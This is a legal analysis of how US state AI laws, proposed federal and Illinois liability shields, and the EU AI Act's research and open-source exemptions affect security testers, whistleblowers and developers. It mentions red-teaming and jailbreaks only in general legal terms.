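Disclose.io recommends Connecticut's wording to other states because it excludes authorized tests from the risks that a developer must plan for. But Connecticut does not require developers to plan for any risks. Its law uses the definition to help decide which employee warnings to protect, and it protects slightly fewer of them when the definition is narrower. The wording would do more for security testers in California or New York, where developers must write safety plans.

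### Whether developers will refuse legitimate security work

Disclose.io reviewed ten bills in seven states, including the four that became law. It found that none regulates security researchers or gives a safe harbor to those who use a frontier model for authorized work. It is concerned that developers will respond to the laws by refusing to help with such work. A company with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to turn down a request that looks like hacking, and most of the bills give it no reason to ask whether the system's owner agreed. Only a handful of companies provide the leading models, so a tester refused by all of them has few alternatives.

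Disclose.io acknowledges that this is an inference about how companies will behave, and that AI companies were refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills.

The casualty thresholds are the best reason to doubt the argument. An authorized test of a hospital's payroll system will not kill or injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage, and Michigan's bill raises the casualty threshold to more than 100 people. Disclose.io accepts that the bills, read literally, do not apply to ordinary security research. It replies that developers have to control what a model can do long before anyone is hurt. A model that can break into a payroll system may also be able to break into a power station, and the developer often cannot tell which one a user has in mind.

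SB 53 gives this reply some support. A large developer must define the capabilities it considers dangerous, describe its safeguards and comply with its own plan, or risk a penalty of up to $1 million. If the company promises in its plan that a model will refuse to write working attack code, it can be penalized for breaking that promise. It can change the plan, but it must publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) praises mandated transparency for holding developers to their safety commitments. This transparency also makes it harder for a company to drop a commitment that turns out to be too cautious.

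However, the company writes the plan, so it can promise to verify customers' identities and give security firms access that it denies to others. None of these laws penalizes that choice. The penalties are also small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Helping a real attacker could cost it far more than the penalties in lawsuits and lost customers, so business caution probably explains most refusals.

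Researchers could test the argument by sending the same authorized security requests to models released before and after SB 53 took effect. A rise in refusals would be hard to interpret, though, because models also became much better at hacking during that period, which gave companies another reason to be careful.

A better definition of "cyberattack" would solve only part of the problem. Disclose.io distinguishes such a definition from a safe harbor, which would forbid a developer to treat an authorized test as misuse. It reports that no state has passed a safe harbor of this kind. A safe harbor would have to specify what proof of permission a developer must accept. Otherwise attackers could falsely claim permission, and a company that believed them would be helping with a crime.

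### Whistleblower protection for insiders

These laws protect employees of AI companies much more than outside testers. SB 53 protects a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which plainly includes a company's own red-teamers. It protects their reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk. It does not protect disclosures to journalists or outside researchers.

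Employees who suffer retaliation can sue and may recover their legal fees. If they show that their report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Researchers who rely on a section 1201 exception are in a much weaker position.

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, already protected employees who report suspected violations of law. SB 53 leaves that law in place for everyone, including employees outside its new definition of covered employees. SB 53 mainly adds protection for warnings about dangers that may be legal. It now protects a safety researcher who tells the attorney general about a reckless but lawful training run, but not a software engineer on another team who gives the same warning.

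The July draft would have protected that engineer, because it covered every employee of a large developer. Under the same draft, if an outside firm helped a developer assess or manage catastrophic risk, the developer could not have used a contract to stop the firm or its employees from reporting a catastrophic risk to the attorney general or a federal authority.

By September, both protections were gone. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. The final text also requires a "specific and substantial danger", where the draft had required only that the company's activities pose a catastrophic risk. However, legislators broadened the definition of a catastrophe by lowering the threshold from more than 100 casualties to more than 50.

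Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. "Illusion" is too strong for safety staff, who gained new rights. It is fairer for contractors, who might assume that a law advertised as protecting whistleblowers covers them. However, contractors are no worse off than before SB 53, because the amendments removed only a proposed protection. Some may also count as employees under California's strict employment test, whatever their contracts call them.

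The lost rule on outside firms would have helped evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI, for example, could not have enforced a confidentiality clause to stop Apollo from warning the attorney general about a catastrophic risk. But the rule covered only contracts and policies that prevented disclosure, so OpenAI could apparently have responded to a warning by ending Apollo's work.

The July draft would also have made developers publish how much access outside evaluators had before a model's release, and any limits on what those evaluators could tell the public or the government. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize only "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company can comply without mentioning that it refused requests for access. Apollo and Transluce had to negotiate for the right to disclose such limits themselves.

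Illinois copied California's definition of a covered employee but left out most of the remedies. Its AI law bans private lawsuits and does not list retaliation among the violations that carry a civil penalty. An employee fired for a protected report would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the AI law preserves. The law also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It keeps employees' reports made under section 30 out of public records, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20. A court would probably correct the error, but an employee deciding whether to report has to consider the chance that it won't.

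Connecticut's section on frontier developers forbids a developer to have a rule, policy or contract that allows punishing whistleblowers. OLR (2026), the legislature's research office, describes the section as a ban on the punishment itself, but a company could argue that firing a whistleblower without such a policy does not violate it. Only the attorney general can enforce the section. Connecticut also leaves evading human control out of its definition of catastrophic risk, so an employee who fears that a model could escape oversight must connect that fear to a weapon, a cyberattack or a serious crime.

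New York's RAISE Act does not mention whistleblowers, but Section 740 of the state's Labor Law already protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Section 740 covers many individual contractors as well as employees, so a freelance safety tester at a New York AI company may be better protected than one in California, where legislators wrote a special law and then removed contractors from it.

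An outside tester with no contract does not qualify for whistleblower protection under any of the four AI laws, and would not have qualified under California's July draft. These laws protect people from losing their jobs or from contracts that silence them, and this tester has neither a job at the company nor a contract with it. The tester can write to an attorney general, as anyone can, but the company can still sue over how the tester obtained the evidence.

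## Defences for developers who test their own systems

Texas's AI law mentions red-teaming only to protect the company whose system has the flaw. An outside tester who reports a flaw may therefore give the company a defense and get nothing in return. Colorado passed a similar defense in 2024 but replaced the law before it took effect. Two later bills, one in Congress and one in Illinois, would go further by shielding developers from lawsuits if they publish information about their models.

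### What the Texas law forbids

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) has been in force since January 2026. Most of its prohibitions depend on intent. A company may not design a system that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or build one with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. If a hiring system rejects more women than men, that result alone does not prove intent.

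These definitions already protect a company whose model goes wrong by accident. If red-teamers find that a chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm, the company has probably not violated the Act, so it doesn't need a defense. A defense matters more under the few rules that don't require a bad motive. Under one, any violation of the state's older biometric law, which restricts companies from capturing people's face geometry or fingerprints without consent, also violates the Act. Another requires health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment.

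The Act also rules out civil penalties for a system that nobody has deployed. A company that tests a model before release and fixes what it finds is therefore safe from penalties even without a red-teaming defense.

### The Texas defense, element by element

Under section 552.105(e), a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred, through testing (including red-teaming), by following state agencies' guidelines, or through an internal review. Only a defendant relying on an internal review must also substantially comply with the generative AI profile of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, or with another recognized framework for managing AI risks.

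The law firm DLA Piper (2025) presented compliance with NIST's framework as a separate safe harbor. On that reading, a company could avoid liability by following the framework even if it had discovered no violation. The grammar better supports the narrower reading, that the company must have discovered one, because the whole list depends on the words "discovers a violation".

The defense does not require the company to fix anything. Read literally, it would protect a company that learned of a violation and carried on. The attorney general could reasonably argue that carrying on after a warning is evidence of intent, and that it might be a new violation that the company did not need to discover. Courts must also interpret the Act in a way that promotes its purposes, which include protecting people from "known and reasonably foreseeable risks".

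Under a literal reading, the attorney general's own notice could also give every company the defense. The attorney general must notify a company in writing before suing it, and is arguably an "other person who believes a violation has occurred". A court would probably reject this argument, since accepting it would leave almost no violations for the Act to penalize.

After the notice, the company has 60 days to cure the violation. The attorney general cannot sue if the company does so, documents the cure and changes its policies to prevent a repeat. A company that can fix its mistake therefore has little use for the discovery defense, which matters most when the damage cannot be undone, such as when the company has already sold the face data it collected. Each incurable violation carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000, compared with $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation that the company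 fails to cure.

Only the attorney general can enforce these rules in court, so people harmed by a violation cannot sue under the Act. But the discovery defense applies only "in an action under this section" and does not defeat negligence or other claims that an injured person has under other law.

### When an outsider finds the flaw

Suppose a photo app in Texas uses AI to recognize its users' friends and stores measurements of the friends' faces without asking them. A tester whom the company has banned opens a second account, discovers the practice and emails the company the evidence. If the attorney general later sues under the AI law, the company can use the email to show that it discovered the violation through feedback.

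The tester gets no defense, no reward and no right to keep the account. The company can still sue over the second account under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the email that helps the company against the state would also help it prove that the tester used that account. The attorney general could still pursue the company under the older biometric law, which has its own penalties, but that would not help the tester.

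The tester might do better to complain to the attorney general first. The Act requires that office to run an online complaint form, and a complaint made through it lets the office demand information about the system's data, performance and known limitations. But the form is for "consumers", defined as Texas residents acting "only in an individual or household context", which excludes university researchers doing their jobs and anyone who lives in another state. Complaining to the state first also may not defeat the company's defense, because the company does not have to discover the violation before the attorney general does.

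Utah treats warnings differently in its 2021 data breach law, which gives companies with good security programs a defense against lawsuits. According to Workplace Privacy Report's *Utah Is the 2nd State to Create a Safe Harbor for Companies* (2021), a company loses the defense if it had actual notice of a threat, failed to take known remedies within a reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result. An outsider's email warning of a threat therefore gives a company in Utah a reason to act, while in Texas the same email may protect a company that ignores it.

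Texas also has a "regulatory sandbox", a program that lets approved participants test innovative AI systems without a license they would otherwise need. This helps a company trying out a new product, but not someone who prompts another company's chatbot, because prompting doesn't require a license.

### Colorado's defense and what replaced it

The Colorado General Assembly (2024) included a stricter version in its AI Act. A company had an affirmative defense if it discovered and cured a violation as a result of feedback, red-teaming or internal review. It also had to otherwise comply with NIST's general AI risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard, or with an approved alternative. The company had to prove all this, and the defense applied only in actions brought by the attorney general.

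Feedback counted only if the company encouraged its users or business customers to provide it. The photo company could not easily have relied on an email from a tester it had tried to shut out. The defense gave companies a reason to invite reports, but it did not require them to promise not to sue the people who sent them.

No company used this defense. The governor signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, a few weeks before the 2024 Act was due to take effect (Morrison Foerster, *Colorado Hits Reset*, 2026). The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a pending challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay it.

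The new law covers automated systems that influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care and similar matters. Companies must give notice that they use such a system, keep records, and offer human review of adverse decisions where commercially reasonable. The law has no red-teaming defense, though adversarial testing would seldom uncover a missing notice. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to cure a violation if a cure seems possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

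Complying with the new law is no defense under any other law, and people keep their existing rights to sue over discrimination or defective products. If a company's red-teamers find that its hiring tool disadvantages older applicants, the company can fix the tool, but an applicant the tool has already harmed can still sue.

The definitions help some researchers a little. A person who builds and uses such a system solely for research, and not for real decisions, is not a "developer" and has none of a developer's duties. This helps a professor who builds an experimental hiring tool, but not one who tests a company's tool without permission.

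### The RISE Act: immunity in return for disclosure

The Texas and Colorado defenses apply to penalties that the same laws created. The federal *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, would instead take away claims that people can already bring under state law. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced it in June 2025 as S. 2081.

The bill covers errors by AI products that licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use to serve clients. Before deploying a product, the developer must publish a model card, a technical document covering matters such as training data, test results and limitations. It must also publish the model specification, which includes hidden instructions and any guiding document used in training. It may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation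 of the product's known limitations and failures.

A developer that meets these conditions is immune from civil liability unless it acted recklessly or committed willful misconduct. The immunity also doesn't cover fraud, knowing misrepresentation, or any use outside professional services. It mainly eliminates negligence claims. Suppose a doctor relies on an AI product that recommends a dangerous dose. The patient can sue the doctor, but that claim may fail if the doctor had good reason to trust the product. If the developer was careless but not reckless, the patient could then have nobody to recover from.

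*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from Senator Cynthia Lummis' office, says that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI" and that professionals would remain responsible for their advice. Professionals would also know more about their tools, and outside testers could read a model's hidden instructions without using a jailbreak to extract them.

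The duty to keep these documents current creates a less helpful incentive. A developer has 30 days to update them after it "discovers a new and material failure mode", and it loses immunity if missing that deadline causes a later injury. A company that stops looking for failures after release never triggers the deadline itself, unless not looking amounts to recklessness. An outside tester can trigger it by reporting a failure, which gives the tester more influence than under the Texas law but no more protection.

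The bill had not advanced beyond introduction by August 3, 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027. The tracker also lists the AI LEAD Act, from Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley, which had not advanced either. It would do roughly the opposite by creating a federal right to sue over harm caused by AI systems.

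### Illinois SB 3444: a shield for catastrophes

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, introduced as SB 3444 in February 2026, would protect developers from liability for much larger harms. It covers cases where a frontier model causes or materially enables the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

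The defence applies only if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. The developer must also have published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a report with a summary of its test results. The protocol must describe the developer's tests and say whether it will use outside evaluators, though the developer may say it will use none. The bill sets no minimum standard for the tests.

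A developer can skip both documents if it does not reasonably foresee that the new model will differ materially in capabilities or risk from one it has already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar safety protocol can also qualify by accepting the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

The casualty threshold perversely protects developers when more people die. If a careless developer's model helps somebody kill 90 people with a chemical weapon, the victims' families can still sue the developer, but if the toll reaches 100, the shield bars their negligence claims. The bill also requires the developer to follow its protocol only "prior to the release", so a company that later abandoned its promised monitoring could keep the shield unless a court found it reckless.

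PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reported that OpenAI supported SB 3444 and that critics called it unusually permissive. According to the Illinois General Assembly's official bill history, *SB3444* (2026), the Senate extended the committee deadline three times, then returned the bill to its Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which preserves existing remedies. SB 3444 will lapse if it does not pass before the legislature's term ends in January 2027.

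### Whether a small or open-source developer could qualify

Texas requires the least of small developers. A volunteer who gives away a model and receives an email about a violation has discovered it through feedback, which takes neither a framework nor a lawyer. The same section protects a developer when "another person" uses its system in a prohibited way. That protection is probably more useful to people who publish open-weight models, since they cannot control what strangers do with them.

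Colorado's 2024 defense would have been harder to qualify for, because following two risk management frameworks takes staff and records, while even a three-person company can run a red-team exercise in an afternoon.

The RISE Act's definition of "developer" includes anyone who modifies an AI product or sells it under their own name. An open-weight developer that already publishes its training data and instructions could meet most of the conditions for immunity with little extra work. A small company that adapts another firm's closed model for dentists might not be able to meet them, because it cannot publish training sources and instructions that its supplier keeps secret. It would have to persuade the supplier to disclose this information or go without immunity.

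SB 3444 covers only people who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million in computing costs. Almost every small developer falls below both thresholds and would get no shield, however careful it was. Some could be worse off than under current law. If a small company adapted a large developer's open-weight model and the result contributed to a catastrophe, victims who could no longer sue the large developer would have more reason to sue the small one. Neither shield would remove the separate duties that open-source developers face under other AI bills.

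### Rewarding companies that look for faults

Supporters of these defenses point out that when a company tests its own system, it creates a written record of the system's faults, which a prosecutor or an injured customer can use in court. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise the company to test less or write less down. If discovering a fault gives the company a defense, the lawyer has a reason to advise it to test more and write more down.

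American states have tried a similar incentive in cybersecurity. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, enacted in 2018, gives a company an affirmative defense to tort claims that its poor security led to a data breach. To qualify, the company must maintain and follow a written security program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as one of NIST's. The program can be smaller if the company has fewer resources or less sensitive data. None of the AI measures allows for this as clearly. Utah, Connecticut, Iowa, Tennessee and Oklahoma had adopted their own versions by the end of 2023, according to Locke Lord's *More Safe Harbor Protections* (2023).

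| Measure | Must the company fix the flaw? | Whose claims can it defeat? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 149 | No, read literally | The attorney general's | In force |
| Colorado's 2024 Act | Yes | The attorney general's | Replaced before it took effect |
| RISE Act | No, but it must disclose the flaw | Those of people harmed by AI errors in professional services | Not passed |
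| Illinois SB 3444 | No | Those of people harmed in a catastrophe | Not passed |
| Ohio's cybersecurity law | No separate duty, but it must follow its security program | Those of breach victims who sue in tort | In force |

Critics object that companies will do the paperwork and neglect the care it is meant to record. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a cybersecurity shield in 2024, saying that protecting companies for substantial compliance "incentivizes doing the minimum when protecting consumer data". The bill's sponsor, Mike Giallombardo, said in Florida Trend's *Liability Protection* that full compliance "is nearly impossible" because the standards change so often, and that the shield would encourage businesses to do more. Both could be right about different companies. A business with no security program would have to improve to qualify for the shield, while one that already exceeded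 the standard could cut back and keep it.

Ohio's defense for companies that conform to a security framework may matter less than either side expects. A breach victim who sues for negligence already has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, so a company with a sound security program would often win without the statute. The defense hurts victims most when a company conforms to a framework overall but makes a careless mistake that a court would otherwise have held against it.

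The defense may not save companies much money either. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that Ohio's legislature expected fewer lawsuits and quicker dismissals. But another firm, ZwillGen, notes that there is no standard process for certifying compliance with NIST's standards, so a company may struggle to prove that it meets them. If the two sides dispute whether it does, the judge will need evidence, and the company will have to pay for the stage of the case it hoped to avoid. A Texas company that relied on its internal review could have the same trouble proving that it "substantially complies".

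Nobody appears to have measured whether Ohio's law made companies more secure. The spread of similar laws shows only that legislators like the idea. A useful study would compare breaches at similar companies in states with and without the defense, though companies that operate nationally would make the comparison less clear.

The RISE Act and SB 3444 would give developers protection from liability in exchange for disclosure. That exchange works best if customers punish companies whose disclosures reveal a problem. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) examined a large data breach at a major American retailer and found no evidence that demand fell after the company disclosed it. One retailer is a small sample, and a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool may read a model card more carefully than a shopper reads a breach notice. But the result is a reason to doubt that publishing a safety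 report would discipline an AI company as well as the threat of a lawsuit does. The doubt is greatest for SB 3444, because most of the people killed or injured in a catastrophe would not have been the developer's customers.

Colorado's abandoned defense had the best design of the four AI measures. It protected a company that found a fault only if the company also fixed it, and it did not affect injured people's claims. That weakened the incentive to test, because a company's results could still be used against it in a private lawsuit. A legislature could strengthen the incentive by keeping the results of prompt, good-faith tests out of evidence while letting victims prove their case in other ways. This would harm victims less than immunity does, though some would lose their only proof.

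## Research and open-source exemptions in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act protects researchers and open-source developers with exemptions instead of defenses, so they don't have to discover a violation or prove good faith to be protected. Articles 2(6) and 2(8) exempt some research and testing, and Articles 2(12) and 53(2) exempt some open-source AI. None of these exemptions clearly covers an outside tester who probes a chatbot already on sale, but that tester has few duties under the Act.

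Most of the duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, or puts a system into service. A deployer uses an AI system "under its authority" for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. Their duties depend on the system. Article 5 bans some practices, such as social scoring. Detailed rules cover "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring and policing, and Article 50 requires some transparency, such as telling chatbot users that they are talking to a machine. General-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, have separate rules.

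### Article 2(6): AI built only for research

Article 2(6), as consolidated in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, exempts AI systems and models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose" of scientific research, along with their output. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, takes "specifically" and "sole" to mean that the developer must have built the system only for research and must use it for nothing else. Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports this reading because it keeps other AI systems under the Act even when people use them for research. A commercial chatbot therefore doesn't qualify, even if a professor uses it only for research, because the company built it to sell.

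The Act does not define scientific research, though recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. Pistillo suggests borrowing a distinction based on scale and purpose from the EU's chemicals law. There, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up production. By analogy, the exemption would cover a model that researchers train to deceive people so that they can study deception in a laboratory, but not a system that helps a company build its next product. A court might instead draw on the EU's data protection law, which counts technological development and privately funded work as scientific research.

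*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) points out that the Act's research exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research, so a firm could describe product development as science and keep the results secret. Some scholars think that anyone who relies on the exemption should publish their results, but the Act does not require this.

Article 2(6) may exempt the AI systems that many outside testers build to write thousands of hostile prompts. If a tester builds and uses such a system only for research, the system and its prompts are outside the Act, but the chatbot that receives the prompts is still covered. The tester's system might qualify even if it runs on a commercial model, because the article refers to systems "or" models, which Pistillo thinks could allow one to be exempt without the other.

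### Article 2(8): research and testing before release

Article 2(8) exempts any research, testing or development on AI systems and models, including commercial research, but only "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". If a developer lets METR or Apollo Research examine a model before anyone has started using it, the Act does not cover the examination.

The exemption ends when the developer first supplies the model on the EU market, and it may end earlier. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's "own use", and Pistillo argues that the Act can therefore apply to systems that only a company's staff use. The evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have invited in may well be studying such systems.

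Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, even before release. The Act defines this as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. A start-up that tries out an unfinished triage tool on real patients must therefore either follow the Act's rules for such trials or join a regulatory sandbox. Trying to make a chatbot that is already on sale misbehave probably does not count as real-world testing, since misbehavior is not the chatbot's intended purpose. Article 2(8) still does not exempt it, because the exemption ends once a system is released.

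Recital 109 is the passage that best describes the outside tester. It exempts people who "develop or use models" for scientific research from the duties of general-purpose model providers, and a researcher with a chatbot account uses a model. However, Pistillo notes that a recital cannot override the articles. The tester is also not a provider, so those duties would not apply even without the recital.

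### Whether the outside tester needed an exemption

An outside tester who prompts a company's chatbot might be a deployer, a term Pistillo reads to cover almost any professional use of an AI system. The tester could argue that the company, rather than the tester, has authority over the chatbot, because it runs the system and can close the account. A hobbyist who tests at home is not a deployer on either reading.

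Even a deployer has few duties when the system is an ordinary chatbot. A university would have to support its staff's AI literacy and disclose any deepfakes it published, but neither duty would stop it from testing the chatbot.

Researchers could face more trouble with high-risk systems. From December 2027, Article 26 will require deployers to use these systems according to the provider's instructions. A researcher might test a hiring tool by submitting fictitious applications when the instructions forbid it. If the researcher's university counts as the deployer, the provider could complain that the university has broken the Act. A regulator would have little reason to pursue a test that affected no real applicant, but an express exemption would have removed the doubt.

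Some of the bans in Article 5 also apply to people who merely use a system. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) warns that researchers who study a banned system built by someone else could be liable as deployers. The maximum fine for violating a ban is at least €35 million, and universities can be fined too.

The EU added two bans in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments. Since December 2, 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has prohibited certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Deployers violate these bans only if they use a system for the purpose of generating such material. A tester who gets a forbidden image by accident does not violate the bans, but a red-teamer who deliberately tests whether a model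 will produce one has that purpose.

The ban on child abuse material does not apply to conduct that national law permits under a "without right" defense. Recital 13 gives the example of red-teaming to check compliance with the ban. The exemption helps testers only in countries whose criminal law already allows such tests.

The ban on intimate images of adults has no similar exception. Testers can again avoid the problem by getting the adult's consent, but that does not let them test whether a model protects celebrities. Recital 13 mentions red-teaming only in connection with child abuse material, so a regulator could also infer that red-teaming is not exempt from the ban on images of adults. The new ban leaves these testers worse off in countries where privately creating a fake intimate image of an adult was not an offence. But it gives their reports some weight, because a provider that relies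 on safeguards to comply with the ban must also correct misuse that people report.

### Researchers who publish what they build

Researchers face a larger risk under the Act when they release an AI system of their own. Suppose a university team studying bias builds a tool that ranks job applicants and uses it only in the laboratory. Article 2(6) exempts this use. The team then publishes a paper and puts a working version of the tool online, as machine learning conferences encourage researchers to do. Wernick and Meding argue that Article 2(6) protects putting a system into service but not placing it on the market. By publishing the tool, the team might become the provider of a high-risk system and have to manage its risks and document it for as long as it exists.

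This argument is weak because a system is on the market only if somebody supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity". Free supply can be commercial, so the team cannot rely only on not charging. But the European Commission's general guide to EU product law does not treat occasional supply by charities or hobbyists as commercial. Wernick and Meding reply that the Act also covers public authorities and protects fundamental rights, so "commercial" should include professional activity in general. That is much broader than the word's ordinary meaning. A single upload with a conference paper is probably not commercial, though regular releases with a corporate partner might be.

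Wernick and Meding accept that regulators are unlikely to make universities a priority. They are more concerned that university lawyers will advise against publication whenever the law is unclear. They suggest that researchers could publish a model's weights without the rest of the system, because the high-risk rules apply to systems. They also suggest stating that the release is for research only, but limiting a general-purpose model to research disqualifies it from the Act's open-source exemption.

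### Article 2(12): open-source systems

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems "released under free and open-source licences" unless they are put on the market or into service as high-risk systems, or fall under Article 5 or Article 50. *The EU AI Act* (2024), by the law firm Orrick, calls the exemption surprisingly limited because of these exceptions.

The exceptions to the open-source exemption restore almost every important duty. An open-source tool for screening job applicants is high-risk, and an open-source app that removes the clothes from people's photos is banned. An open-source chatbot must still identify itself as a machine, and an open-source image generator must mark its output as artificial. The exemption still covers systems such as spam filters and programs that sort holiday photos, but these would have few duties under the Act even without it. The main duty it lifts for them is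 to support AI literacy among staff, which the Digital Omnibus weakened. A volunteer with no staff gains almost nothing from the exemption, and is harmed by it only if they assume that an open license is always enough.

### Article 53(2): open-source models

General-purpose models have a more useful exemption. *Article 53*, as published by the European Commission, requires a provider of such a model to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training content. Article 53(2) lifts the first two duties if the license lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider publishes the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use.

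The copyright policy and training summary requirements still apply because publishing a model's weights reveals little about its training data. *Recital 104* gives this reason, and it is sound, since an author can download an open-weight model and still not know whether the developer trained it on the author's books. The case for lifting the other two duties is weaker, because a company that builds on a free model can examine the weights but cannot learn from them which tests the developer ran or which ones the model failed.

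Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists another exemption, Article 54(6), which frees open-source providers outside the EU from appointing a representative there.

Models with systemic risk lose both exemptions. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under recital 104, an open license is not enough to exempt such a model from the rules. More people can look for dangers in an open model, but more people can also misuse it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The provider must therefore keep the documentation, test the model adversarially, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), the Commission starts treating models as general-purpose at about 10²³ operations.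 Article 53(2) therefore mainly helps developers of models between those two thresholds.

### How license terms and money can end the exemption

The European Commission explained its view of these exemptions in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

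According to Wernick and Meding, a developer does not qualify for the open-source exemption if its license allows only research use, even if the license is called "open". The license may, however, include reasonable terms against uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights. A developer may therefore be able to keep the exemption if it bars weapons makers from using its model, but perhaps not if it bars commercial rivals.

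The developer also must not make money from the model, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The European Commission's *Recital 103* interprets this broadly to include charging a price, selling technical support or other services related to the model, and using people's personal data for most purposes other than improving security or compatibility. Posting a model on an open repository does not count by itself, nor do transactions between microenterprises, which in EU law have fewer than ten staff.

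### A free model whose maker starts charging

Suppose a company in Lyon trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations and publishes the weights under a license that lets anyone use, change and share them. The company needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training content, but Article 53(2) excuses it from the other documentation.

Suppose that a year later the company wants to earn money from the model. If it changes the license so that businesses must pay to use the model, the exemption ends for that release. It is less clear whether the exemption ends if the weights stay free for everyone and the company charges only for running the model on its servers. Recital 103 mentions paid services "through a software platform", which seems to describe this business. The company could answer that Article 53(2) itself does not mention money, that nobody has to buy the service, and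 that customers are paying for computing they could get elsewhere. That is a good argument, but relying on it without preparing the missing documents would be risky.

Losing the exemption would not force the company to withdraw the model, but the company would have to produce technical documentation covering how it trained and tested the model. This is much easier to write at the time than to reconstruct a year later. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine noncompliant providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

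Now suppose a company in Porto downloads the free weights and fine-tunes them to rank job applicants. As CADE describes the guidelines, a developer may become the provider of a modified model, particularly if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third of the Lyon model's compute is 10²⁴ operations. If the Porto company uses 10²¹, a thousandth of that, it probably has no duties as a model provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that fine-tuning a model does not automatically bring those duties. The Lyon company's decision to charge does not change this, as long as the license on the downloaded copy remains valid.

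But the Porto company has also built a high-risk system. From December 2027, it will have a provider's duties for that system, even if it gives the system away under an open license. To meet those duties, it will need information about the original model that the Lyon company did not have to record while it was exempt.

Article 25(4) may help the Porto company and burden the Lyon company. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a component, covering the information and technical help the provider needs. Open-source suppliers are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. Read literally, the rule could require the Lyon company, which posted its model for anyone to download, to have a written agreement with a business it has never heard of. The Lyon company could argue that posting a file is not supplying it to a particular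 company. The Digital Omnibus made the question more important by adding fines for breaches of Article 25(4).

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 2(6), 2(8), 2(12) and 53(2), but it changed several of the duties around the exemptions and when those duties start. Wernick and Meding report that the Commission's original proposal recognized a need for guidelines on the two research exemptions, mainly because of research on medical AI. The final regulation does not require the Commission to write any.

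| Duties | When they apply | Does an open-source license lift them? |
|---|---|---|
| Support for AI literacy | Since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 | Yes, for systems that Article 2(12) covers |
| Bans in Article 5 | Since February 2025, but the two new image bans since December 2, 2026 | No |
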